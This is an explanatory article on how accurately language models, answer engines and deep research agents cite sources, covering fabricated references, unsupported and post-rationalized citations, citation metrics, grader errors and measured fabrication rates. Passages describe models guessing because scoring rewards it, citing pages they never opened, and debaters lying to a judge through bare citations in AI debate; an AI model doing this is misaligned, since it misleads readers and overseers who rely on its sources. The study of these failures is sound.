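# Citation accuracy of retrieval-augmented language models and generative search engines

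## What can go wrong with a citation written by a language model?

A citation directs readers to the source that is supposed to support a statement. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, now write many citations, including references to journal articles, links to web pages, and names of court cases. Many readers take these as evidence. But a model can write a correctly formatted citation without looking anything up, and a model that did search can still cite a page that doesn't support its sentence. These failures require different checks, so it helps to know how the model produced the citation.

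### Why a model can write a reference to nothing

A language model writes text one piece (a word or part of a word) at a time. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next piece, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In training, developers adjust the model's numerical parameters until its probabilities fit an enormous body of existing writing. The parameters hold traces of many facts, but they contain no catalogue that the model can consult. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, gives the example of a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence that stops before the year. The model may fill in "1776" because the context has surfaced that fact from the training data, but it will produce a fluent next word even if the context has not.

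References are easy for a language model to fake because they follow rigid templates, which models reproduce especially well. *GhostCite* (2026), a large analysis of citation validity, points out this rigid structure. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) describes invented references in which each part looks plausible but the whole matches no publication. A real journal appears beside a title it never published, or the listed authors have surnames from the right field but never wrote together. The title may closely paraphrase a real one, and the DOI (the permanent code that identifies a publication) may have the right format but lead nowhere.

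In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked three chat models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each model gave a plausible but wrong title and the wrong year. GPT-4o named the right university and roughly the right subject, but the thesis it cited, "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning", does not exist. The real title is "Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning".

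Why a wrong title and not "I don't know"? The lay guide puts it down to training on next-word prediction. Kalai and colleagues disagree: people also produce one word at a time, and the trouble on their account comes from fitting a model to the distribution of language at all. The argument builds on an earlier result by Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They consider arbitrary facts, meaning facts that no rule lets anyone work out, such as a stranger's birthday. For facts like these the plausible false versions vastly outnumber the true ones. Their bound, in words, is

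hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen exactly once in training − miscalibration − small correction terms

where miscalibration measures how far the model's probabilities stray from the frequencies in real text. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a well-calibrated model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds for a model fresh from its first stage of training, before developers do further work to reduce such errors.

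This probably doesn't explain invented references, at least not by itself. Kalai and Vempala observe that most publications appear many times, in indexes and on their authors' web pages, so invented references are not statistically inevitable. They suggest limited capacity as another possible cause, since a model has a limited number of parameters and must store much more than article titles in them. A further cause is how developers score models. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues propose penalizing errors. With a penalty of nine points, guessing has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the answer is more than 90 percent likely to be correct.

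### What a search changes

The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search finds documents and the model writes its answer from them. The reference may then be to a document that the search actually found. How likely this is depends on several steps, which Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) traced in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, using chat logs that 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek donated.

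A model responds to a user's prompt either by answering straight away or by issuing a search request. When the researchers gave the same 1,000 prompts to models from the four companies, some searched much more often than others. A product that can search may therefore still be answering from its parameters. If the model does search, it reduces the prompt to one or more short queries, and it often uses terms from earlier results in later queries.

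A search engine then returns a list of addresses. The list is shorter than in ordinary web search, and its contents depend on the product. Reddit and YouTube ranked at the top of the results for ChatGPT and Grok but did not appear in those for Claude. The system should then fetch the text of the pages, but Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026), in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, found systems citing pages they had never opened.

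The model drafts its answer from both the text it has and the information stored in its parameters, and the answer doesn't show which parts came from which. Amani and colleagues found some claims that only an uncited search result supported, and others that no search result supported. The latter also scored lowest for factual accuracy.

The last step is adding the citation. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes two broad ways to do this. A system can finish the answer and then run a separate search for documents that support it, so the citation cannot reflect where the answer came from. Or the model can write the answer and citations together with the documents in its input, so the citation may reflect where the answer came from but isn't guaranteed to. Most of the web addresses that Amani and colleagues saw in answers came from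 the search results, but the model had evidently generated a few itself.

Kalai and colleagues note that if a model's developers rewarded guessing, retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess when the search finds nothing conclusive.

### Chat models, answer engines and research agents

Systems differ in how much of this process they carry out. A chat model without search skips all of it and generates every reference from its parameters.

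A generative search engine, or answer engine, is a product that answers a query in prose with citations to web pages, usually after one short round of searching. Stanford HAI's *Generative Search Engines* (2023) describes it as a cross between a traditional search engine and a chat model that is supposed to stick to the top search results. Nelson Liu, a Stanford computer scientist whose audit the article reports, cautioned that it is unclear how often these systems depart from what they retrieve.

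A deep research agent searches and reads over many steps, then returns a long cited report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. The agent breaks an open question into smaller ones, reads what it finds, revises its understanding and repeats until it has enough for a report. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of such agents, divides the work into planning, developing questions, exploring the web and writing the report. The extra reading ought to help, but it also puts a longer chain of notes and summaries between a page and the sentence that cites it.

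These types overlap. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) notes that every major provider now sells both web search and a "deep research" mode, so a single product can be any of the three types depending on its settings. Ordinary chat products have also begun to search in several rounds. An error rate for "ChatGPT" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which mode was tested.

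### Citations in an AI debate

Most readers of a cited answer could, with some effort, research the question themselves, but the judge in an AI debate often can't. In AI debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers to a question, and a human or AI judge decides which is right. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do, on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes as a single expert arguing for one answer.

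A debate judge often cannot check a claim except through its source. Irving and colleagues let debaters show the judge a small part of something too large to read whole, such as a piece of a web page, but they add that debate works only if this revealed material "cannot be a lie". Two debaters cannot usefully argue over a coin toss if nobody ever sees the coin. A bare citation can be a lie, because the debater writes both the reference and the description of what the source says. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) concedes that a judge cannot always settle whether a debater has lied.

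### One sentence, five tests

In a fictitious example, two doctors, Okafor and Lind, published a trial in 2021. For six months, 400 adults with moderate asthma took either a new tablet, velorin, or a placebo, and those on velorin had fewer severe attacks. An AI system writes, "In a six-month trial, adults with moderate asthma had fewer severe attacks on velorin than on placebo," and cites Okafor and Lind's report. If the system actually worked from that report, nothing is wrong with this citation.

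A fabricated citation refers to a work, court case or web address that never existed. For example, a language model might write a true sentence but cite a 2022 article by Marsh and Delacroix that nobody wrote. Because the sentence is true, a reader who knows the field may accept it without checking the citation.

A dead web address in a citation may have worked once, or the model may have made it up. Rao and colleagues look up each dead address in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. If the archive holds a copy, they count the address as a stale link, one that used to work. If it holds none, they count the address as hallucinated. This is a sensible working rule, but a missing copy doesn't prove that the address was hallucinated, because the archive never captured every page.

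A misattributed citation credits a real finding from a real document to the wrong source. For example, the link might open Okafor and Lind's report while the answer credits the trial to "Harrow and colleagues, 2019" or to a national health agency. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes a reference to a paper that does not exist from a reference to a real paper with the wrong authors, title, year or DOI.

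It can be hard to tell whether a model has garbled a real paper or invented a new one, for example when the title is slightly off, the year is wrong and one of two authors is missing. Auditors have to pick a cut-off, and their choice affects how many citations they count as garbled and how many as invented. People made errors of this kind long before language models, as *GhostCite* acknowledges, and they occasionally cited works that did not exist, mostly out of carelessness.

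Does it support the claim? Now the answer reads "Velorin reduced deaths from asthma" and correctly cites Okafor and Lind, who did not report on deaths. This is an unsupported citation, and nobody can spot it without opening the report. The standard check is an entailment test: would a reader who accepts the source text also have to accept the claim? Shared words are not enough. Wallat and colleagues imagine an answer that names Berlin as Germany's capital and cites a page praising the city's nightlife. The page mentions Berlin, and the claim is true, and the citation still fails. (Citation recall and citation precision, the two usual scores for answer engines, both count support of this sort, one per statement and the other per citation.)

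A source can support a claim that is false. If Okafor and Lind had run their trial badly, the original sentence would still count as supported. A citation can also fail only because it is in the wrong place. Amani and colleagues found claims that were supported by a page the same answer cited for something else.

A model can state a conclusion more firmly or broadly than the cited documents, taken together, support. This error is known as smoothing. Suppose a source reports that adults with moderate asthma had fewer severe attacks during six months on Velorin. The claim "Velorin prevents severe asthma attacks" is partly supported, but it omits the time period and patient group and implies that the drug prevents all severe attacks. Singha Roy and colleagues set three conditions for smoothing: the claim draws a conclusion from a body of evidence, some of that evidence supports at least part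 of the conclusion, and the conclusion as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence allows.

A strict entailment test would already reject the sentence about prevention, so this test overlaps with the previous one when there is only one sentence and one source. A separate test is useful for longer reports, where a conclusion rests on many documents, some supporting it and others limiting it. A yes-or-no check of one citation at a time can pass every citation even when the conclusion claims more than the documents together support.

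The fifth test is whether the model actually used the source. In this failure, the sentence and citation are identical to those in the sound version, but the model produced the sentence from its parameters, perhaps from a partly retained news story about velorin, and then attached Okafor and Lind's report because it seemed to match. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, call this post-rationalization. The resulting citation is unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions: the document was among those the model retrieved, it supports the statement, and it causally affected the statement. The fifth test covers only the causal condition because support has its own test. The two need separate tests because a model can misreport a page it used, or make a statement that a page supports without having used that page.

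Readers can't tell from the page whether a model based a sentence on the report it cites or wrote it from its parameters. Finding out takes some access to the process, such as altering the retrieved report and checking whether the sentence changes. A model working from its parameters might write that a treatment helps, and cite the same trial report, even if the trial had found no benefit. In a debate where the experimenter assigns each side its answer, debaters always have their position before they search, though they may still take particular statements from the pages they retrieve. A debate judge who opens the report and finds the claim there, at the right strength, can rule on that claim without knowing how the sentence was produced, but a judge who doesn't open it is also trusting the process that produced it.

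## How is citation accuracy measured?

A reader checks a citation by opening the source and judging whether it supports the claim. An auditor who reports a rate must also decide what counts as one claim, how much support is enough, who checks the sources, and which denominator to use. These choices can change the result by tens of percentage points.

### The "according to" test

The usual standard of support is Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS), which comes from Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues' *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (2021). A statement *s* is attributable to *P*, the part of a source that a system offers for it, if an ordinary hearer would agree, with a chosen level of confidence, that "According to *P*, *s*."

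The running example is a Wikipedia paragraph which says that George Harrison was born on 25 February 1943 and released the album "Wonderwall Music" in November 1968. The statement "George Harrison was 25 years old when his album 'Wonderwall Music' was released" counts as supported, although the paragraph never gives his age, because a reader can calculate it from the two dates. The statement "He was 25 years old" can't be judged on its own. Raters must first use the conversation to fill in who was 25 and when.

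Rashkin and colleagues first showed raters the system's output without the source and asked whether they could understand all of it. Raters saw the source only if they could, and then decided whether it supported everything in the output. The order matters because a rater who has already read the source tends to fill in what a vague sentence leaves out without noticing. Raters also had to fail any output that changed a small detail or left out important context.

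### Recall and precision

Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, turned this test into two rates for answer engines:

citation recall = statements that their citations, taken together, fully support ÷ statements that need a source

citation precision = (citations that give full support + partial citations that qualify) ÷ all citations

Each sentence is treated as one statement. Nearly every sentence about the outside world needs a source, even "The Pope is Catholic", because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another. Questions to the user and the system's remarks about itself are excluded.

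A partial citation, which supports some but not all of a sentence, counts as accurate only if all the citations together fully support the sentence and no single one does so alone. Liu and colleagues chose this rule to avoid penalizing systems for combining two sources that each support half a sentence.

Suppose an answer engine writes five sentences about velorin, the fictitious asthma tablet, and attaches six citations, A to F.

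| Sentence | What the cited sources support | Full support? | Citations that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Velorin is a tablet for asthma. | A: all of it | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| 2. Patients on velorin had fewer severe attacks and slept better. | B: attacks only; C: sleep only | Yes, jointly | 2 of 2 |
| 3. The main trial followed 400 adults for six months. | D: all of it; E: the 400 adults only | Yes | 1 of 2 |
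| 4. Velorin reduces hospital stays and deaths. | F: hospital stays only | No | 0 of 1 |
| 5. Doctors usually prescribe it for a year. | No citation | No | None to count |

Recall is 3 out of 5, or 60 percent. Precision is 4 out of 6, or 67 percent. B, C, E and F all give partial support, but only B and C count toward precision, because E adds nothing to D and F doesn't provide a source for the claim about deaths.

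An engine can easily score high on one rate and low on the other. Citing every page on the web after every sentence would give high recall but very low precision, while an engine that wrote ten sentences and cited only one, correctly, would have perfect precision but 10 percent recall. Liu and colleagues therefore also report citation F1, the harmonic mean of the two rates. The velorin answer has a citation F1 of 63 percent.

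### Replacing the raters with a model

Checking citations by hand is slow. In Liu and colleagues' audit of 1,450 queries on four engines, raters took about four minutes per answer. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, automated the check with an entailment model, a language model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. Their benchmark, ALCE, takes 1,000 questions from each of three existing collections and has systems cite 100-word passages instead of whole web pages.

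To measure recall, the software joins all the passages a sentence cites and tests whether they entail the sentence. The sentence scores 1 if they do, and 0 if they don't or if it has no citation. Precision is harder to measure because the entailment model outputs only yes or no and cannot detect partial support. Gao and colleagues therefore test whether each citation can be removed. A citation fails if its passage alone does not entail the sentence and the remaining passages still do. If the cited passages together do not entail the sentence, all its citations fail.

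This rule also gives the velorin answer 4 out of 6, but the two rules can give different results. If sentence 2 also cited a second sleep study, G, then B, C and G would all count under Liu and colleagues' rule. Under ALCE's rule, C and G would both fail because removing either one would leave enough support for the sentence, and only B would count. Gao and colleagues also used a third, more lenient rule when they had people check the software. It passes any partial citation if its sentence has full support, so E passes too and the original six citations score 83 percent. All three rules are called citation precision.

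The software agreed with human labels on 85.1 percent of recall decisions and 77.6 percent of precision decisions. Its overall scores were much closer to the human ones. For ChatGPT on one of the collections, recall was 74.7 percent by human labels and 75.3 percent by the software, presumably because mistakes in the two directions cancelled out. Tuning a system to a score inflates that score. When Gao and colleagues used the software's own recall score to choose the best of four drafts, the mistakes cancelled less well, and recall was 79.3 percent by human labels but 83.9 percent by the software.

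Citation scores are also a poor measure of an answer's overall quality. Gao and colleagues point out that a system could return the top search result word for word, cite it and get almost perfect citation scores, so the ALCE benchmark scores fluency and correctness separately. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), a survey of the field, counts nine studies that reused ALCE and only one other benchmark that researchers had used more than once.

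### What the rate is a rate of

The velorin answer can yield very different figures without anyone changing their mind about a single source.

| What the auditor counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Citations that count as support | 4 of 6 (67%) |
| Sentences with full support | 3 of 5 (60%) |
| Sentences with full support, leaving out uncited ones | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Separate facts with support | 6 of 8 (75%) |
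| Whole answers with full support | 0 of 1 (0%) |

Splitting sentences 2, 3 and 4 in two produces the separate facts. Sentence 4 is then credited for the fact about hospital stays, where before it received no credit. In the Liu audit, results differed widely by unit, with 74.5 percent of citations supporting their sentences but only 51.5 percent of sentences fully supported by their citations.

A rate per query must also account for questions that the engine declines to answer. NeevaAI, one of the four engines in the audit, gave no response to 22.7 percent of queries. If citations fully supported every statement in half of such an engine's answers, it would score 50 percent per answer and 39 percent per query. Both figures are valid, but an engine can raise the first by skipping hard questions.

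The method of averaging also affects the score. If one answer has two sentences, both supported, and another has 18, nine of them supported, pooling the sentences gives 11 out of 20, or 55 percent. Averaging the two answers' rates, 100 and 50 percent, gives 75 percent.

### From one statement to a whole answer

Someone who relies on a whole answer wants to know how often everything in it has support. Let *p* be the probability that any one statement has full support, and let *n* be the number of statements. If statements succeed or fail independently, like separate coin tosses, their probabilities multiply. Two statements both have support with probability *p* × *p*, three with probability *p* × *p* × *p*, and so on, so that

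probability that all *n* statements have support = *p*ⁿ

If 90 percent of an engine's statements are supported, and each statement's support is independent of the others, a ten-statement answer has a 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent, chance of being fully supported. Even if 99 percent are supported, a 50-statement report has roughly a 39 percent chance of containing at least one unsupported statement.

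The assumption that errors are independent is probably false. Liu and colleagues found lower citation recall on open-ended essay questions than on questions with short factual answers. They suspect that engines write unsupported sentences when the search finds no page that answers the question. If so, errors are concentrated in the answers to hard questions.

Suppose that every statement is supported in four out of five answers, and that in the fifth each statement has a 50 percent chance of being supported. The average per statement is still 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, but the share of ten-statement answers that are fully supported is now 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5¹⁰, or just over 80 percent. The expected number of unsupported statements per answer is still one, but they are concentrated in fewer answers.

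Clustering of errors can raise the share of fully supported answers to 90 percent at most, which happens if every statement is unsupported in a tenth of answers and the rest have no errors. Errors can also be spread more evenly than chance would produce. If every answer contained exactly one unsupported statement in ten, the rate per statement would still be 90 percent, but no answer would be fully supported. Auditors therefore can't work out how often whole answers are supported from the rate per statement alone, and have to count the fully supported answers.

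Clustering also affects how much a reader should trust the rest of an answer after finding one bad citation. If errors are independent, each of the other nine statements still has a 90 percent chance of being supported. In the clustered example, the answer must be one of the bad ones, so the chance for each of the other statements falls to 50 percent.

### How reliable are the readers?

All other measures are judged against human ratings, and human raters disagree a fair amount. Liu and colleagues had only one person rate most of the answers in their audit, but three people rated each of 250 answers. Pairs of raters agreed 82.0 percent of the time on whether a citation supported its sentence, and 82.2 percent of the time on whether a sentence had full support. Two raters who each erred independently on one yes-or-no decision in ten would agree about as often (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82). Some of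 the disagreement must come from ambiguous sentences.

Rashkin and colleagues trained nine full-time raters over several rounds, and the raters' pairwise agreement on whether the source supported the text was 88 to 92 percent. Agreement with experts was lower, at 86 percent for news summaries and 78 percent for answers in a conversation. This was a small test, in which two of the paper's authors served as the experts and worked through 50 examples of each kind. The experts were stricter than the raters where the wording was vague. In one case, the raters accepted an answer saying that John Mayer had created a charity fund, although the source's sentence about the fund gave only the surname. Leniency shared by all the raters does not cancel out in a large audit the way random errors tend to.

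Li, Yue and colleagues (2024) built *AttributionBench* to test automatic graders on claims and evidence from seven earlier datasets. Half the claims are supported and half are not, so random guessing would score about 50 on macro-F1, which is close to plain accuracy on an evenly split test. GPT-3.5, the best-known model they trained for the task, scored around 80. They judge this far from good enough for practical use. That seems a little harsh for the claims from Liu and colleagues' audit, where the trained GPT-3.5 scored 82, about the rate at which two of the human raters had agreed. Their judgment is fair for ExpertQA, a set of specialist questions written by experts, where no grader scored above 62.

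Whether a grader wrongly passes or wrongly fails claims matters more than how many errors it makes. On the claims from the Liu audit, GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step, wrongly passed 19.5 percent of all items and wrongly failed 8.5 percent. Since half the items were unsupported, it passed 39 percent of the unsupported claims and failed 17 percent of the supported ones. With those error rates, an engine with support for 90 percent of its claims would score about 79 percent and an engine with support for 50 percent would score 61, which would shrink the gap between them from 40 points to 18.

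Li and colleagues reviewed 321 of GPT-3.5's mistakes by hand. In 66 percent of them, the model had missed or misread a detail. For instance, it accepted a source's statement that a man "fell out of favor with the regime" as evidence that he "became a traitor". Stricter instructions barely helped overall, because the model then accepted fewer unsupported claims but rejected more supported ones. Showing it the user's question didn't help either, because it then rejected evidence that supported the claim but did not quite answer the question.

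A language model used as a grader may also be too lenient with answers generated by the same model. *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models* (2023), the source of some claims in *AttributionBench*, reports that GPT-4 was about 85 percent accurate when grading answers from Microsoft's new Bing. Bing also ran on GPT-4, and the paper warns that this may have skewed the result.

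All these graders date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates may not apply to the models that auditors use now. A newer model's general ability doesn't show how well it grades, either. An audit needs to compare its grader's judgments with human judgments on a sample of the claims being audited, and to report wrong passes and wrong failures separately.

### Sources that the reader cannot see properly

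Even a perfect reader can't check a citation if the page won't open. Liu and colleagues gave raters an "Article Not Accessible" option for paywalls and dead links. How an auditor counts these citations can affect measured precision as much as how well the pages are read. If 10 of 100 citations can't be opened and 72 of the other 90 support their claims, precision is 80 percent if the auditor excludes the 10 and 72 percent if they count as failures. Excluding them makes sense for a paywall, which a subscriber could get past, but is much harder to defend for an address that the model made up.

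Truncated text can cause apparent grading errors. In 26.8 percent of the mistakes that Li and colleagues examined, the human raters had seen the whole web page, while the model got only the sentences that a rater had copied out. Li and colleagues stress that this difference also puts some of the human labels in doubt.

Even classifying the errors takes judgment. One claim was that Ireland last qualified for the World Cup in 2002. According to the extract, by 2026 Ireland would not have been in the finals since a campaign "24 years earlier". GPT-3.5 rejected the claim, and Li and colleagues attribute the error to the extract, which they consider insufficient to verify the claim. But 2026 minus 24 is 2002, so a reader who knows which finals the extract refers to can easily do so.

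Pages also change between the day an engine cites them and the day an auditor looks. An auditor can detect changes by saving the page's text and comparing checksums, which are short codes that change if any character does. Matching checksums mean that the saved text is the same, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the cited content changed, because a new advertisement or time stamp is enough to alter the code. Some sites also block software that saves pages, and the software may be unable to handle PDFs or video, so an automated audit can mark a citation as unreadable when a person could easily open it.

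### The same question, different sources

An answer engine may cite different pages each time it is given the same query. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) submitted 200 queries on each of three consumer topics (bird feeders, running gear and multivitamins) to Google Gemini, OpenAI's SearchGPT and Perplexity, once a day for nine days in February 2026. For each pair of answers to the same query, he divided the number of websites cited by both answers by the number cited by at least one. Two answers that cite six websites each and have four in common score 4 out of 8, or 0.5.

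The median score was about 0.3 for Gemini, between 0.33 and 0.40 for SearchGPT, and 0.5 for Perplexity. Two runs of the same query cited the same set of sites in at most about 8 percent of pairs, and almost never for Gemini. Between 6 and 9 percent of SearchGPT pairs had no site in common. These figures are based on whole websites, not individual pages, so two answers counted as identical may cite different pages.

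Changes to the pages don't seem to explain the shifts in citations. Most checksums for the leading sites stayed the same from day to day, and the citations also shifted between runs ten minutes apart. (Sielinski contradicts himself on whether Gemini was included in the ten-minute runs, so the daily runs are better evidence for that engine.) He works for the company IQRush and writes for marketers who track how often engines cite a brand's website. His study also covered only three shopping topics. He did not test whether the cited pages supported the claims they were cited for, and an engine could in principle change its sources daily and keep the same citation precision.

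Still, an audit that asks each question once sees only one of many possible answers. Checking its result later requires the saved answers and pages, because asking again may give a different answer. The usual margin of error may also be too narrow. On the first of the nine days, nationalgeographic.com received 3.2 percent of Gemini's citations about bird feeders, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 4.2 percent, but its average over all nine days was 0.5 percent. The interval accounted for chance in which answers were sampled that day, but not for changes in Gemini's behavior between days.

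### Reading a reported rate

- What is the denominator: citations, sentences, separate facts, answers or queries?
- Do uncited sentences count as failures, or has the auditor left them out?
- How does the auditor treat partial support, declined questions and pages that would not open?
- Did the reader, human or model, see the full source text as it stood when the engine cited it?
- If a model did the grading, how often did it wrongly pass and wrongly fail claims that people had checked, and had anyone tuned the system to that grader?
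- How many separate answers do the citations come from? A thousand citations from 50 answers are weaker evidence than a thousand from 500, because errors cluster.
- Which product and mode did the auditor test, on what dates, and how many times did each question run?

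## How often do models cite works or pages that do not exist?

Walters and Wilder (2023) were the first to systematically measure how often models fabricate references. According to Naser's *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), they had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short literature reviews on 42 topics without web search, then checked all 636 references by hand. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55 percent of its references, and GPT-4 18 percent.

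Rao and colleagues, who summarize the same study, report that 43 percent of GPT-3.5's real references and 24 percent of GPT-4's also had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page number. Only about 26 percent of all GPT-3.5's references and 62 percent of GPT-4's were therefore both real and free of such errors. The fabricated references always named a real journal, and they included a link more often than the real ones did (18 percent against 5 percent).

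### Newer models without search

Naser asked ten newer models for references in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI, again without search, and collected 69,557 citations. Software looked up each citation in three scholarly databases and scored the closest match from 0 to 100. The title counted for 60 percent of the score, and the authors and the year for 20 percent each. Naser counted a citation as real if it scored at least 80 and as hallucinated otherwise. The hallucination rate under this rule ranged from 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini to 56.8 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5.

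A lot depends on the cut-off. Naser's figures for all ten models together work out as follows:

| Citations that count as nonexistent | Share of all citations |
|---|---|
| Score below 80 (Naser's main rule) | 41.7% |
| Score below 65 | 17.4% |
| Score below 50 | 4.5% |
| Score below 30 | 2.5% |

To test the rule, Naser had another model search the web for samples of the citations. That model judged 71 of 75 citations with scores of 65 to 79 to be real works, but only 8 of 75 with lower scores. So the main rule counts many real works with slightly garbled details as nonexistent, and a cut-off of 65 is probably more accurate. With that cut-off, the range for the ten models falls to 9.3–23.8 percent.

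An invented title made of stock phrases from its field will share words with some real title in a large database, so it can easily score above 30 or even 50. The low figures at the bottom of the table therefore do not support Naser's inference that models mostly distort real references and seldom invent new ones.

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software detects fake references. The May 2026 version of the paper gives no fabrication rate for any model that writes references, so the 11–57 percent range should not be credited to it.

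The rate also depends on what the user asks for. In Naser's audit, it was 26.6 percent for references on AI and 50.1 percent for those on structural engineering, which has fewer openly available papers for a model to learn from. All ten models had higher rates when prompted for "recent and influential" references (74.1 percent pooled) than for "seminal and foundational" ones (55.0 percent pooled). Both pooled rates exceed the overall 41.7 percent, apparently because they cover only some of the prompts. Older, famous works appear in many training documents, while a recent paper may have come out after training ended.

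Newer models were not always better. OpenAI's rate fell from 45.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini to 11.4 percent for GPT-5-mini, but Anthropic's rose from 48.8 percent for Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8 percent for Haiku 4.5. These were all small, cheap models, so the companies' larger models may do better.

*GhostCite* reports a wider range across 13 models, from 14.2 percent for DeepSeek to 94.9 percent for Hunyuan. Naser's figure for DeepSeek-V3.1 was 28.9 percent, or 14.0 percent with the looser cut-off, so the choice of cut-off could account for a twofold difference between two audits of similar models. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* warns against comparing such studies directly, because they differ in how they request references, which details they check and how they define hallucination. Turning on web search had no consistent effect in *GhostCite*, but a model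 with search available may not use it, so this result is weak evidence about references that a model looked up.

### Web addresses from systems that search

Systems that search usually cite web addresses, which are easier to check than references to articles because software can try to open them. Rao and colleagues checked addresses this way in two collections of answers. The first, DRBench, has 100 research questions in Chinese and English, with answers that other researchers had collected from 23 systems. Rao and colleagues analyzed the answers from ten of these systems, made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

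Software requested each cited web address and counted it as non-resolving if the request failed to connect or returned any error other than "forbidden", which many publishers' sites send to any automated visitor. The software then looked up each non-resolving address in the Wayback Machine and counted it as fabricated if there was no archived copy.

| System | Addresses | Non-resolving | Fabricated (no archived copy) | Stale |
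|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 with search | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini with search | 296 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0% |
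| GPT-4o mini with search | 402 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 5.2% |

The two ranges in Rao and colleagues' abstract, 3–13 percent fabricated and 5–18 percent non-resolving, come from these figures. The paper also gives a total of 53,090 addresses for DRBench, but the ten systems in the table account for only 23,269. The rest presumably came from the 13 systems left out of the table, three of which appeared to have fabricated every address. All ten systems in the table date from 2025 or earlier.

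Search seems to reduce citations of pages that do not exist. Rao and colleagues cite an earlier medical study by Wu and colleagues (2025), in which only 40 to 70 percent of the URLs from models without web access were valid. Every system in the table had a higher share of valid URLs.

Together, the two deep research agents fabricated 10.7 percent of the web addresses they cited, against 4.8 percent for the eight systems with ordinary search. Rao and colleagues conclude that deep research agents fabricate more, but this rests on one product. Gemini's agent supplied 73 percent of the two agents' addresses and fabricated 13.3 percent of its own, a higher rate than Google's with ordinary search. OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5 percent, a lower rate than any of OpenAI's four models with ordinary search.

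The difference is even larger per report. Gemini's agent cited about 113 URLs per question, so a typical report had about 15 that counted as fabricated. OpenAI's agent cited about 41, of which one or two counted as fabricated. Rao and colleagues suggest that an agent may combine the URLs of several pages it has read into a plausible new one, and that OpenAI may allow its agent to cite only pages it has visited. Both explanations are guesses, because the researchers couldn't see how either product works internally.

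### Is the fabricated rate a lower bound?

Rao and colleagues call their fabricated rates conservative lower bounds. But gaps in the archive push the rates up, because they make some stale links count as fabricated. Let *F* be the true share of addresses that are fabricated, *S* the true share that are stale, and *c* the share of stale pages that the archive holds. Then, leaving other errors aside,

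measured fabricated rate = *F* + (1 − *c*) × *S*

When *c* is below 1, the measured rate is higher than *F*. Rao and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, but their description of the method mistakenly claims the opposite, that incomplete coverage hides fabricated addresses.

Their other arguments are about how many addresses are dead. They opened a sample of "forbidden" addresses in a real browser and found that 99.7 percent belonged to working sites, so leaving these out hides very few dead pages. The same check found that 34 of 65 addresses that had failed to connect also belonged to working sites. The main analysis counted failed connections as non-resolving, which also inflates the rates.

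Some errors do lower the count of fabricated addresses, as Rao and colleagues claim. Certain sites answer every request with a working page, so a fabricated address there counts as live. Nobody has measured the net effect of errors in both directions, so the 3–13 percent range is an estimate that could be too high or too low.

The difference between the two agents is more reliable than their individual rates. If the archive holds 80 percent of stale pages, the formula gives a true rate of 12.0 percent for Gemini's agent and just under 2 percent for OpenAI's. If it holds two-thirds, the rates are 10.7 and 0.2 percent. Poor archive coverage could explain the gap only if the archive had saved a far smaller share of the pages Gemini's agent cites than of those OpenAI's agent cites.

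The zeros in the table may be unreliable. OpenAI's four models with ordinary search cited roughly 109 dead addresses in total, and the archive had no copy of any of them. Rao and colleagues infer that the models fabricated them all. That is possible, but real search results usually include a few pages that have since gone offline. The archive search could also have missed some copies. If a product adds a tracking code to its links, a search for the exact address may not find a page that the archive holds.

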